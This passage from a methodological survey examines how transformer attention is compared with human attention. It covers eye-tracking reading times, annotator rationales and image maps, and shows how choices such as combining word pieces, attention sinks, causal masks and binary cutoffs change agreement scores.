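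*An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (2020) and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues add the scores of a word's pieces. *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, as with "ailments", which its tokenizer splits into three pieces. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) and Mihaila take the maximum. To convert a whole attention matrix, Wu and colleagues add the columns of a word's pieces, because a word receives all the attention its pieces receive, and average the rows, so that the attention each word gives still sums to 1.

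Adding up the attention on a word's pieces best fits the idea of attention as a share, but it tends to give higher scores to words with more pieces. If attention were spread evenly over the pieces, a word split into three would score three times as high as an unsplit one. Tokenizers mostly split long and rare words, which people also look at for longer. In the data of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, word length alone had a correlation of 0.43 with total reading time. Part of the agreement between summed attention and reading time may therefore come from the tokenizer. Taking the mean removes this advantage, but it can lower the score of a word whose last piece carries little information.

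It is unclear how much the rule matters in practice. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum, but it combined tokens into whole examples in a prompt, so its result is only weak evidence about combining fragments of single words.

Punctuation also needs a rule. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added a punctuation mark's attention to the neighbouring word, because their eye-tracking software usually treated the mark as part of that word. In the film sentence, a full stop would raise the score of "superb".

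### Attention sinks

A head's softmax weights must sum to 1, so the head has to distribute all of its weight even when no token is relevant. In most trained language models, much of this spare weight goes to the first token, which is often a start-of-text marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and co-workers on a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7 per cent of attention on average across layers and 83 per cent in one layer.

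*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep the model from mixing too much information between tokens. On this account, weight on a sink largely serves to keep the other vectors unchanged.

If the sink is a start marker, researchers can delete it and renormalise the remaining weights. Suppose a marker receives 46.7 per cent of model A's attention and the eight words divide the rest in their original proportions. The weight of "superb" falls from 0.42 to 0.22, and renormalising restores it to 0.42. If there is no marker and the sink falls on "The", deleting it would remove a word of the text. If "The" were kept, it would have a weight of 0.48 although no annotator marked it. The absolute differences between A's weights and the normalised annotator shares would then sum to 1.04, up from 0.20. Model B, whose attention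 is almost even, would look slightly more human than A, with a sum of 0.98.

Even with a marker, the order of the steps affects the scores. Averaging the heads before deleting the marker gives little influence to a head that put 90 per cent of its weight on the marker. Deleting the marker and renormalising each head before averaging gives that head's remaining 10 per cent as much influence as the full attention of a head that put no weight on the marker.

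Sinks are harder to remove in pictures. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes research that found them on image patches with little information, such as those that might cover a plain background. These patches are part of the picture, so deleting special tokens leaves them in the map. The overview also mentions recent evidence that sinks encode information about the whole input, so deleting them may discard something the model uses.

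### The causal mask

A decoder's causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) connects the mask with attention sinks, since every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself.

The mask makes the average over rows misleading. If a decoder reads the film sentence without special tokens, and each word attends evenly to all the words it can reach, "The" gives itself a weight of 1, "plot" gives 0.5 to "The" and 0.5 to itself, and so on. Averaged over the eight rows, "The" receives 0.34 and "superb" 0.016, a more than twentyfold difference due only to position. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own experiments used no mask, advise correcting for the tokens each position can reach before applying their methods to decoders. One simple correction for a row average is to divide each word's score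 by the score it would get under even attention.

Using only the last token's row avoids the unequal counts, because the last token can attend to every word. Rollout brings back the bias toward early words. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, as the number of causal attention layers grows, the weight traced back to the input converges on the first token regardless of the text.

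The residual connection counteracts this, but only if its share is realistic. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed half with a share measured separately in each layer, based on the sizes of the vectors contributed by the attention step and the residual connection. They tested ten language models, including versions of Qwen and BLOOM, on up to three collections of text. They compared the rollout scores with how sensitive the predicted next word was to the token at each position. The mismatch was the average distance that weight would have to move along the text to make the two agree, as a fraction of the text's length. It was 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured shares.

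The improvement is for positions averaged over many texts, so it doesn't show that the corrected rollout finds the right words in any single text. It still makes standard rollout a poor choice for comparing current generative models with people.

Wu and colleagues found a human signal that fits the mask. They compared the attention from each word to each earlier word with the number of times readers' eyes jumped back between the same two words. This gave them 7,421 word pairs from 148 sentences, and they didn't need a single score per word. Highlights can't be compared this way because annotators mark words rather than pairs. Annotators have also usually read to the end before they mark "drags", whereas a decoder's vector at "drags" can't contain any information about "superb", which comes later.

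### Learned combinations

Researchers can fit a rule to human data instead of fixing one in advance. Wu and colleagues kept the heads of a layer separate and used regression to find the weighting that best predicted the backward eye movements. Mihaila left BERT unchanged and trained a small neural network, ExpNet, on human and machine-made rationales. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 weights from BERT's last layer, which are the attention from the classification token to that token and back in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1.

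Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third, so its training included no rationales for the test task. Its token F1 was 0.398 on film reviews, 0.468 on grammatical errors and 0.473 on hate speech. On the same three tasks, the average of the last layer's heads scored 0.327, 0.353 and 0.362, and the best of the thirteen existing methods scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396.

The direction of attention also mattered. On film reviews, a version restricted to attention from the classification token did almost as well as the full network (0.397), while one restricted to attention towards that token reached only 0.269. On hate speech, attention towards the classification token did best, at 0.503. Most studies that use the classification token's row leave out attention towards the token.

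Some of ExpNet's advantage comes from how it selects words. The existing methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens per text, while ExpNet marked every token with a score above 0.5. On film reviews, ExpNet had lower precision than GAE, one of the two best existing methods there (0.285 against 0.391), but much higher recall (0.660 against 0.316). These figures imply that ExpNet marked about 2.3 times as many tokens as the annotators did, and GAE about 0.8 times as many. Some existing methods slightly outperformed ExpNet on grammar and hate speech when measured by AUROC, which needs no cutoff.

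ExpNet's scores suggest that BERT's attention contains information about which words people will mark, and that some of this information carries over between tasks. But Mihaila fitted ExpNet's combination of attention to rationales, so a high score is not evidence that BERT distributes its attention as people do.

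## How closely does model attention follow graded human attention?

Studies that keep both model and human attention graded report correlations from about zero to nearly 0.7. This spread comes partly from how researchers reduce model attention to one score per word, and partly from differences in the human data, such as how many people read each text. Even the high correlations need a baseline for comparison, because word length or word frequency alone also correlates fairly well with reading times.

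### Attention and reading times in single sentences

In 2022, Brandl and colleagues tested simple predictors on the same data as the models. The data come from ZuCo, a public collection of eye-tracking recordings. Twelve native English speakers read 400 sentences from film reviews and 407 from Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia sentences, their task was relation extraction, or identifying how the people or things in a sentence are related.

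Brandl and colleagues averaged each word's total reading time across participants and compared these averages with the models' scores using Spearman's correlation, a rank correlation that, like Kendall's τ, is 1 when two rankings are identical. The table shows the average correlation within a sentence.

| Predictor of reading time | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last-layer average | 0.11 | 0.09 |
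| RoBERTa, last-layer average | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| T5, last-layer average | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |

RoBERTa and T5 are transformers trained on more text than BERT was. Word rarity is the negative logarithm of a word's frequency in a large collection of British English. Psychologists developed the E-Z Reader, a computer simulation of eye movements. It uses word predictability and rules about how the eyes move, but no information about the task.

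The last-layer averages barely predict human attention. Hollenstein and Beinborn used the same average in 2021, alongside gradient-based saliency, which scores a word by how sensitive the model's output is to it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list saliency and attention flow among the alternatives to raw attention that have given promising results.

The gain from attention flow over the last-layer average may come mainly from using the first layer. Brandl and colleagues conclude that attention has to be traced through the layers to compete with the E-Z Reader, but in their appendix, flow calculated from BERT's first layer alone reached 0.63 on the film reviews and 0.60 on Wikipedia, practically the same as flow through all twelve layers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues didn't use flow and still found that encoders match reading times best in their first layer, which would fit this explanation.

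The last-layer average also differs from reading time in how concentrated it is, which a rank correlation does not measure. Brandl and colleagues measured concentration with entropy. Converted to word counts, their figures mean that human reading time on the film reviews was as spread out as if it had been divided evenly among about 11 words of a 17-word sentence. The equivalent is about 12 words for BERT's attention flow, but only about 5 for its last-layer average.

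### Word length and rarity

In the film sentence, the number of letters in each word has a correlation of 0.88 with the total reading times of the invented reader who went back to "drags". The correlation is 0.93 for model A's attention, 0.89 for model B's and 0.86 for model C's. Word length therefore matches the reading times better than model C does and almost as well as model B, although it takes no account of what the words mean.

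Word rarity is also a strong baseline in the ZuCo data. It did as well as BERT's attention flow on the film reviews (0.64 against 0.63), and BERT was clearly better only on the Wikipedia sentences. RoBERTa and T5 did worse than word rarity on the reviews and equalled it on Wikipedia.

An equal correlation doesn't prove that attention merely reflects rarity, because the two could match different aspects of the reading times. The partial correlation measures what is left of the agreement between attention ($a$) and human reading time ($h$) after removing the effect of rarity ($f$):

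$$r_{ah\cdot f} = \frac{r_{ah} - r_{af}\,r_{hf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{af}^2)(1-r_{hf}^2)}}$$

On the film reviews, BERT's attention flow correlates with human attention at 0.63, and word rarity correlates with human attention at 0.64. If flow and rarity correlated with each other at 0.5, the partial correlation between flow and human attention, controlling for rarity, would be 0.47. At 0.8 it would be 0.26, and at 0.9 it would be 0.16. Brandl and colleagues compared each predictor with the human data but not with the other predictors, so the actual partial correlation is unknown.

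The breakdown by part of speech suggests that attention flow doesn't capture finer distinctions between words very well. On the film reviews, its correlation with reading time was only 0.12 among proper nouns, and 0.16 among ordinary nouns and among verbs. A map can correlate highly with reading time over a whole sentence by ranking most nouns and verbs above most articles and prepositions, even if it ranks the nouns themselves almost at random. Correlations tend to fall when the words compared are more alike, but that can't fully explain the low values here, since the E-Z Reader's correlations were very consistent across parts of speech.

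The models also did worse on words that were hard to predict from the preceding ones. The E-Z Reader still had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 on the least predictable words, and on the film reviews the transformers had higher correlations than it did only on the most predictable ones. Readers tend to dwell on unexpected words, so this is a substantial gap.

A much simpler model shows how much word-level properties alone can explain. In *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) used the film reviews from ZuCo and a second collection, ETSA-II, for which seven people read 392 texts and labelled them positive or negative. For the comparison with gaze, they chose a sentiment classifier whose attention layer works directly on the word vectors. Because no layer mixes information between words, a word has the same score before the softmax in every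 sentence.

Such a model can't use context. Yet its four highest-scoring words included about half of the four words that people looked at longest in ZuCo, and about 40 per cent in ETSA-II. In a 17-word sentence, two random choices of four words would share 24 per cent on average. So a fixed list of word weights can find many of the words people look at longest.

Many of these words are probably adjectives. In ZuCo, adjectives were 1.7 times as common among the model's top three words as in the whole sentence, and 2.1 times as common among the three words with the longest total reading time. That makes sense for film reviews, where adjectives often express the opinion. But adjectives also tend to be longer and rarer than function words, so people might look at them longer even if they did not care about the reviewer's opinion.

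### Agreement by chance

Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's attention with random attention as a baseline. The correlation was 0.22 on ZuCo and 0.20 on ETSA-II. These averages are above zero because they took the absolute value of each sentence's correlation before averaging, so positive and negative values could not cancel out.

For two unrelated rankings of $n$ words, the average absolute correlation is approximately

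$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which gives 0.20 for 17 words. The reported values are therefore about what chance would produce. Zhao and colleagues take them as a sign that attention is not random, but two random maps would correlate just as weakly. The better evidence is that the model's top words overlapped more with human gaze than with random attention.

The chance baseline depends on the measure and the dataset. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and rises as they differ, was 0.15 between the model and random attention on ZuCo but 0.07 on ETSA-II. A divergence of 0.10 from human gaze would therefore be better than chance on ZuCo but worse than chance on ETSA-II.

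### Agreement between readers

Even a model that perfectly reproduced people's average reading pattern would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recorded reading times contain noise. A few readers may happen to linger on a word or skip it. Averaging over more readers reduces the noise. If the reading times of any two people correlate at $r$, the highest correlation to expect with the average of $k$ readers is

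$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

With an assumed $r$ of 0.4, the ceiling is:

| Readers averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected correlation | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

A correlation of 0.6 would then be close to the ceiling for a comparison with one reader but well below it for a comparison with twelve. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, but Brandl and colleagues found that the two hardly differed in their data.

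The number of readers matters for the chatbot answers studied by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues. Their 24 participants each read two answers to each of 30 prompts, giving 1,440 readings of 652 answers, or about 2.2 readers per answer. Readers also skipped about half the words. The correlation between word length and total reading time is 0.43 across all the answers and 0.49 across the 214 that all three people in a group had read. Since the predictor is the same, the difference must come from the human data or the choice of texts. The models' correlations were also higher on these 214 answers, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that averaging over more readers helped.

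Brandl and colleagues provide an approximate human benchmark. Participants read 48 sentences in ZuCo both normally and for relation extraction, and the average reading times in the two conditions correlated at 0.72. BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.69 with normal reading and at 0.62 with reading for relation extraction.

BERT comes close to the human level of 0.72, but a model could score higher. Both human averages contain noise, while a model that captured the underlying pattern exactly would have none. If people read the same way in both conditions, such a model could reach $\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.85, with either average. If the task changed how they read, part of the gap between 0.72 and 1 comes from that change rather than from noise, and the ceiling is higher still.

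### Reading to answer questions

In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that answer questions better also attend more like people. They used 32 film plots of 200 to 250 words and 23 native English speakers, who read a plot and chose one of five answers to a question about it. Participants answered 93 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the group.

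Sood and colleagues compared three kinds of model, using an ensemble of nine for each. Two were older designs, one based on recurrent networks (LSTMs) and one on convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect patterns in short stretches of text. The third was XLNet, a transformer. For each plot, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between average human and average model attention. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is 0 for identical maps. They then correlated this divergence with the number of models in the ensemble that answered correctly.

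| Ensemble | Accuracy on the full validation set | Correlation between divergence and number of correct models |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

The negative values mean that when more LSTMs or CNNs answered correctly, their attention was closer to people's. These values are not correlations between model attention and human gaze, and they don't measure how close the two were.

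Another possible explanation is that reading patterns differed between the two sets of plots for reasons unrelated to the models. Sood and colleagues chose 16 plots on which most of the LSTMs and CNNs had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded. Different people read the two sets, and the readers of the difficult plots also did two other comprehension tasks in the same study. If the reading patterns did differ for such reasons, XLNet's attention would probably also be closer to human attention on the easier plots. This would not show up in its correlation, however, because nearly all the XLNet models answered nearly every question correctly, which left almost no variation in correctness.

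Sood and colleagues also found that the LSTMs' attention was closer to people's than XLNet's, even though XLNet was more accurate. The difference was statistically significant but small (0.003 in average divergence), and the CNNs did not differ significantly from either. XLNet's scores came from its last layer, and using another layer might have reversed the order, since last-layer averages did poorly in the study by Brandl and colleagues. The safest conclusion, which Sood and colleagues also draw, is that high accuracy does not require human-like attention.

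### Chatbot answers and current language models

A 2025 study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues extended the comparison to Llama, Mistral and other decoders. These models are closer to current chatbots than BERT is, though still small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

BERT and RoBERTa agreed with total reading time more closely than the decoders did. Among the encoders, the BERT models were closer than the RoBERTa models, as in the ZuCo results. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that encoders have an advantage because processing text in both directions is more like human reading. Their scoring method could also be responsible, because averaging over rows favours early words in a decoder. A fair test would need to correct for this, and the procedure they describe does not.

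Three of the decoders were reward models, which score how well an answer fits a prompt. Their attention to the answer was closer to people's when the input also included the prompt, which the participants had read before the answer. The comparisons between encoders and decoders used only the answers as input.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also report stronger correlations on preferred answers, although some BERT models had higher averages on the rejected ones. The volunteers who labelled the original dataset chose which answers counted as preferred, and the eye-tracking participants agreed with those labels only 58 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models attend more like people when people like what they are reading.

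### Fine-tuning and scale

Fine-tuning a model for the task people are doing has not reliably made its attention more like human attention. In the study by Brandl and colleagues, fine-tuning left the correlation of BERT's attention flow with reading time at 0.63 on the film reviews and changed it from 0.61 to 0.60 on Wikipedia. The correlation for BERT-large's last-layer average fell from 0.28 to 0.17 on the reviews and from 0.14 to −0.06 on Wikipedia.

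The stability of flow is unsurprising because fine-tuning changes mainly the later layers, as Brandl and colleagues note, and flow from the first layer alone accounts for nearly all the agreement. The film reviews are also a weak test of whether training on a task helps. According to Zhao and colleagues, the ZuCo participants read them normally and had to rate the film for only 47 of the 400 sentences. They may have paid little attention to sentiment in the rest.

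Relation extraction is a better test because the participants had a task. On the 48 sentences they read twice, BERT's flow, word rarity and the E-Z Reader all matched normal reading better than reading for the task. For fine-tuned BERT, the correlation was 0.67 with normal reading and 0.61 with task reading. So training on the task didn't make flow follow the changes the task caused in people's reading. Last-layer attention fit task reading better after fine-tuning (0.23, up from 0.12), but this is still a weak correlation, and it doesn't appear in the full set of Wikipedia sentences.

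Newer models show a similar pattern. The basic version of Llama 3.1 generally matched readers' attention more closely than the version trained to follow instructions or a reward model built on Llama 3.1. However, the evidence on task training is mixed, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Guojun Wu and co-workers that found it to be important.

Model size has made little difference to how closely attention follows human reading. Attention flow in BERT-large correlated with human attention at 0.62 and 0.57 on the two parts of ZuCo, slightly below the smaller BERT. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that size had minimal influence, and that Llama 3 and 3.1 agreed with readers less than the older Llama 2. None of these models is close in size to the largest current systems, so much larger models might still differ. But the results suggest that a model can perform better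 without its attention matching reading times more closely.

### Attention to pictures

The standard human attention data for pictures come from VQA-HAT, which Das and co-workers introduced in 2016. People saw a blurred picture with a question about it and sharpened the parts they needed to answer correctly, which produced a graded map of the picture. Sharpening is more deliberate than looking, and someone who can recognise a train in the blurred picture may not bother to sharpen it. The map therefore shows the parts people wanted to see in more detail, which aren't always the parts they used to answer.

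Das and co-workers compared these maps with model attention by rank correlation. Farinhas, Martins and Aguiar (2021), in *Multimodal Continuous Visual Attention Mechanisms*, used Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, because models give every region of a picture some weight and the order of the many tiny weights means little. They tested three kinds of attention in a network that answers questions about pictures:

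- discrete attention, which gives a separate weight to each of about 500 regions
- unimodal continuous attention, which covers the picture with a single soft-edged ellipse
- multimodal continuous attention, which combines up to four such ellipses.

| Attention | Divergence from human maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.64 | 70.9% |
| Unimodal continuous | 0.59 | 70.7% |
| Multimodal continuous | 0.54 | 70.8% |

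The accuracies are for the general question-answering dataset, not VQA-HAT. They are almost the same, so a network's attention can be more human-like without its answers being more accurate.

Farinhas and colleagues attribute the advantage of multimodal attention to its ability to cover several objects at once, for example when the question is how many sheep there are. But for 80.8 per cent of pictures their method chose only one ellipse, the same kind of shape that unimodal attention fits. If the whole average gain of 0.05 came from the remaining 19.2 per cent, the gain there would have to average 0.26. In the three examples they compare with human maps, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.06. The proportion of single-ellipse pictures may be different on VQA-HAT, but the figures suggest that something else contributed, perhaps differences in how the two networks were trained.

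It is also unclear whether 0.54 is a good result, because Farinhas and colleagues don't report the divergence between two people's maps or that of a simple baseline. The divergence of a completely even map can be calculated for a simple case in which people sharpen part of a picture uniformly and leave the rest blurred. With base-2 logarithms, for which the maximum divergence is 1, it would be 0.76 if people sharpened a tenth of the picture, 0.61 if they sharpened a fifth and 0.55 if they sharpened a quarter. So the three reported values could be much better than even attention or no better, depending on how much of each picture people sharpened.

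An ellipse fixed at the centre would be a harder baseline to beat. Photographers usually place their subject near the middle, so the ellipse would often overlap with the human map without using the picture or the question. This baseline would be especially useful for judging unimodal attention, which has the same basic shape. Without that comparison, the improvement from 0.64 to 0.59 could mean that the model found the right object more often, or only that a compact shape near the middle of a photograph matches the human map better than weights scattered over 500 regions.

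## What is lost when graded values become a binary mask?

Many studies turn attention into a binary mask before comparing models with people. This requires a cutoff for the model's weights and often another for the annotator shares. In the film sentence, a common pair of cutoffs makes model B, whose attention is nearly even, appear to match people exactly as well as model A does.

### Cutoffs for annotator shares

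A majority vote over the ten marks on the film sentence gives the same mask as a threshold of 0.5, keeping only "drags" and "superb". The union, like the "lenient" hate-speech target, keeps every word that anyone marked, and the intersection, like the "conservative" target, keeps only words that everyone marked.

The union and the intersection depend heavily on the number of annotators. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators would mark "acting". The union then includes it 49 per cent of the time with three annotators and 89 per cent of the time with ten. The intersection includes a word that 60 per cent would mark 22 per cent of the time with three annotators and less than 1 per cent of the time with ten. So two datasets can have masks of very different lengths even if their annotators mark words in the same way.

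With two annotators, as in HateBRXplain, a majority vote is not really possible. A word that only one of them marked has a share of exactly 0.5, so a threshold of "at least 0.5" gives the union of their marks and "more than 0.5" gives the intersection.

Researchers can also rank the words by annotator share and keep the top few, but then they have to break ties. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, had three annotators per text and broke ties at random. In the film sentence, a three-word human mask would contain "superb", "drags" and either "plot" or "acting", chosen at random.

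### Cutoffs for model scores

A fixed threshold selects every word that scores above a set value. Camburu and co-workers used 0.1 for scores from explanation methods, but Kamp and colleagues object that such scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer. This is unavoidable for attention weights because they sum to 1. At most nine words can exceed 0.1 in a text of any length. In the film sentence, the threshold selects all eight words for model B, whose smallest weight is 0.11. If B spread its attention just as evenly over 20 words, the threshold would select none.

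Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring words, whatever their scores. Kamp and colleagues list earlier studies that fixed k at 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11. Other researchers derive k from the length of the rationales. Mihaila used the average number of marked words in each dataset's training data, which gave 3 for film reviews, 15 for grammatical errors and 9 for hate speech. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) used the average share of a text that people highlighted, which was 19 per cent in e-SNLI, where people explain how two sentences are logically related, and 26 per cent in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions.

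The average highlighted share fits many individual texts badly. In e-SNLI, the average was 19 per cent and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. The average also depends on what annotators are asked to do. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports that, in one collection of film reviews, the original rationales cover 7.2 per cent of the words, while the fuller ones that DeYoung and colleagues collected cover 31.4 per cent. Using the fuller set would make k more than four times as large for the same kind of text and the same task.

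### Cutoffs that vary from text to text

The simplest alternative to an average is to select as many of the model's highest-scoring words in each text as people marked in that text. A model that ranks the marked words highest then matches the human mask exactly, but the comparison no longer tests whether the model's scores indicate how many words matter.

Kamp and colleagues instead use the model's scores to decide how many words to select. Their dynamic top-k method selects a word if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence average. They tested this on e-SNLI with six explanation methods, none of which was attention. The average number of words selected ranged from 4.5 to 7.3, depending on the explanation method, while annotators highlighted about 4.

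The average weight in the film sentence is 0.125. For models A and B, the peaks above it are "drags" and "superb" (assuming that the last word has to exceed only its left neighbour). For model C, they are "plot" and "superb". Model C also gives "drags" an above-average weight of 0.20, but the adjacent "plot" has 0.21, so the rule treats the two words as a single signal and keeps only "plot".

Dynamic top-k selects only local peaks, and two neighbouring words cannot both be peaks, so it can select at most two words of a four-word phrase. This makes it a poor match for people who highlight phrases, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge.

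*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compares other cutoffs for the peaks and recommends the average of the positive scores only. This cutoff reduced the selection for Integrated Gradients from 7.3 words to 3.5. The change matters for methods that also give negative scores. Attention weights after a softmax are always positive, so their cutoff stays the same.

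Brinner and Zarrieß instead learn the cutoff from human rationales. For each review, they calculate the share of words with a score above 0.1. They then use the human rationales of the other reviews to predict what percentage of words to select, with a regression that gives most weight to reviews where that share was similar. This adapts to both the text and the explanation method, but it requires annotated data. The resulting evaluation score also depends partly on how well the regression predicts the length of the rationale.

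### Intersection over union and token F1

Once both maps are masks, most studies compare them with intersection over union (IoU) or token F1. Let $m$ be the number of words in the model's mask, $h$ the number in the human mask and $t$ the number in both. Precision is $t/m$, the fraction of the model's words that people also selected, and recall is $t/h$, the fraction of the human words that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

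$$\text{IoU} = \frac{t}{m+h-t}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2t}{m+h}$$

For a single pair of masks, either measure determines the other:

$$\frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}} = \frac{2t/(m+h-t)}{(m+h)/(m+h-t)} = \frac{2t}{m+h} = F_1$$

IoU and F1 always rank models identically on a single text, because each IoU corresponds to one F1 and a higher IoU means a higher F1. An IoU of 1/3, for example, is always an F1 of 1/2. But averages over several texts can rank models differently. Suppose one model has an IoU of 1/3 on each of two texts, and another has 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The second model has the higher average IoU (0.38 against 0.33) but the lower average F1 (0.43 against 0.50). Instead of averaging, Mihaila adds up the counts from all texts and calculates a single F1, which gives texts with many selected words more influence.

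A third measure with a confusingly similar name, IoU F1, compares whole phrases. It adds another cutoff by counting a human phrase as found only if the model selected a phrase that overlaps with it at an IoU above 0.5. In the film-review experiment by Brinner and Zarrieß, two explanation methods had almost the same token F1 (0.435 and 0.432), but their IoU F1 scores were 0.04 and 0.125.

The IoU expected by chance rises with the number of words selected. If people and a model each picked two of the film sentence's eight words at random, their average IoU would be 0.18. With four words each, it would be 0.36. A score of 0.36 is therefore twice the chance level for two-word masks but no better than chance for four-word masks.

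Masks of different lengths also can't match perfectly. If the model always selects four words, its IoU can't exceed 0.25 on a text where people marked one word, or 0.5 where they marked eight. Heyen and colleagues explained the answers of four models, with 22 to 304 million parameters, using LIME, which scores words by removing some of them and observing the output. On e-SNLI, every model's IoU with human highlights was between 0.25 and 0.28, and they conclude that agreement does not improve with size. The length mismatch probably accounts for some of the gap between these scores and 1. It limits all four models equally, so it can't explain the absence of a trend by itself, though it may have made real differences between them look smaller.

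A badly chosen k can make attribution methods hard to tell apart. On grammatical errors, where Mihaila used a k of 15, raw attention had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.214. These figures imply that it selected every word the annotators marked and 4.7 times as many words as they did overall, presumably because most sentences had no more than 15 tokens and his procedure selects such sentences whole. The other methods selected nearly the same words, so their F1 scores all fell between 0.32 and 0.36. This narrow range reflects the cutoff more than the methods. On film reviews, with a k of 3, F1 scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

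### The film sentence as a pair of masks

The human mask is set by majority vote, and each model's mask contains its top two words. Models A and B both select "drags" and "superb", the same words as the human mask, so both have an IoU of 1. Model C selects "superb" and "plot". It shares one word with the human mask out of the three that either contains, so its IoU is 1/3. Model C's weight on "drags" is only 0.01 lower than its weight on "plot", and if the order were reversed, its IoU would also be 1.

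Other cutoffs give different results from the same ten marks and the same attention weights:

| Human mask | Model mask | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Top 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Majority | Weight above 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Intersection | Top 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Union | Top 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

Model A scores 1 in every row. Model B ranges from 0 to 1 and scores higher than C in only one of the four rows. B's 0.60 in the last row depends on a tie. "Plot", "but" and "acting" all have a weight of 0.12, and only two of them fit into the top four. Mihaila breaks ties in favor of the earlier word, which selects "plot" and "but". If the tie had gone to "plot" and "acting", B would have scored 1.

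### Order and distance

A mask discards the ranking of the words on each side of the cutoff. B reverses the order of "drags" and "superb", but this doesn't affect the comparison because both words are set to 1 in the human mask and in the top-two masks of A and B.

A mask also distorts the differences between words' values. In annotator shares, "drags" is 0.4 below "superb" and 0.4 above "plot". The majority mask reduces the first difference to 0 and raises the second to 1. In model C's mask, the difference of 0.01 between "plot" and "drags" becomes 1, while the difference of 0.29 between "superb" and "plot" becomes 0. Because of this distortion, model B can get the same score as model A, even though B gives "superb" only 1.4 times as much attention as "the" and A gives it 21 times as much.

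Psychologists have long discussed the same problem in questionnaire scores. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes two people who score just below and just above the median. A median split puts them in different groups, although each may be much further from someone in their own group.

### Minority views

If the same person made the only marks on "plot" and "acting", the majority mask drops everything that distinguished that person's reading from the others'. The union would keep these marks but would give a word that one person marked the same value as a word that all five marked.

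Combining annotators by majority vote can also create a mask that matches no annotator's marks. Suppose one of three annotators marks "plot" and "drags", another marks "drags" and "superb", and the third marks "plot" and "superb". Each word has two votes, so the mask contains all three words, although no annotator marked more than two. If each annotator marks a different single word, the mask is empty, and every model that selects anything has an IoU of 0.

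The share of annotators who marked a word shows how large a minority was, but not who was in it. Kamp and colleagues therefore recommend that future datasets record which annotator marked which words, so that researchers can study how differences between people affect agreement with a model.

### Stability near the cutoff

Small changes near a cutoff can have large effects. Moving 0.01 of model C's attention from "plot" to "drags" raises its IoU from 1/3 to 1. Moving 0.17 of model A's attention from "drags" to "superb" leaves its IoU unchanged, because the 0.11 left on "drags" is just enough for second place.

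The human mask is unstable too. If 60 per cent of all potential annotators would mark "drags", a majority vote of five would still leave it out 32 per cent of the time, and the mask would contain only "superb". If k were set to the number of words in the mask, model B's IoU would then fall from 1 to 0 without any change in the model, because its highest weight is on "drags".

Comparing phrases instead of words might make masks less sensitive to such small differences. Kamp and colleagues found that explanation methods often picked different words from the same phrase. When one method selected the noun in a two-word phrase such as "the ships", another selected "the" about half the time. A word-by-word comparison counts this as a complete mismatch.

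Average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69 when a phrase counted as selected if any of its words were. The agreement score for two masks equals $(1+\text{IoU})/2$, so average IoU rose from 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that rise comes from chance agreement. Comparing each method's scores with a randomly shuffled copy gave an IoU, averaged over the six methods, of about 0.15 for words and 0.32 for phrases. Agreement therefore exceeded chance by about the same amount in both cases, and the evidence that phrases make the comparison more informative is weak.

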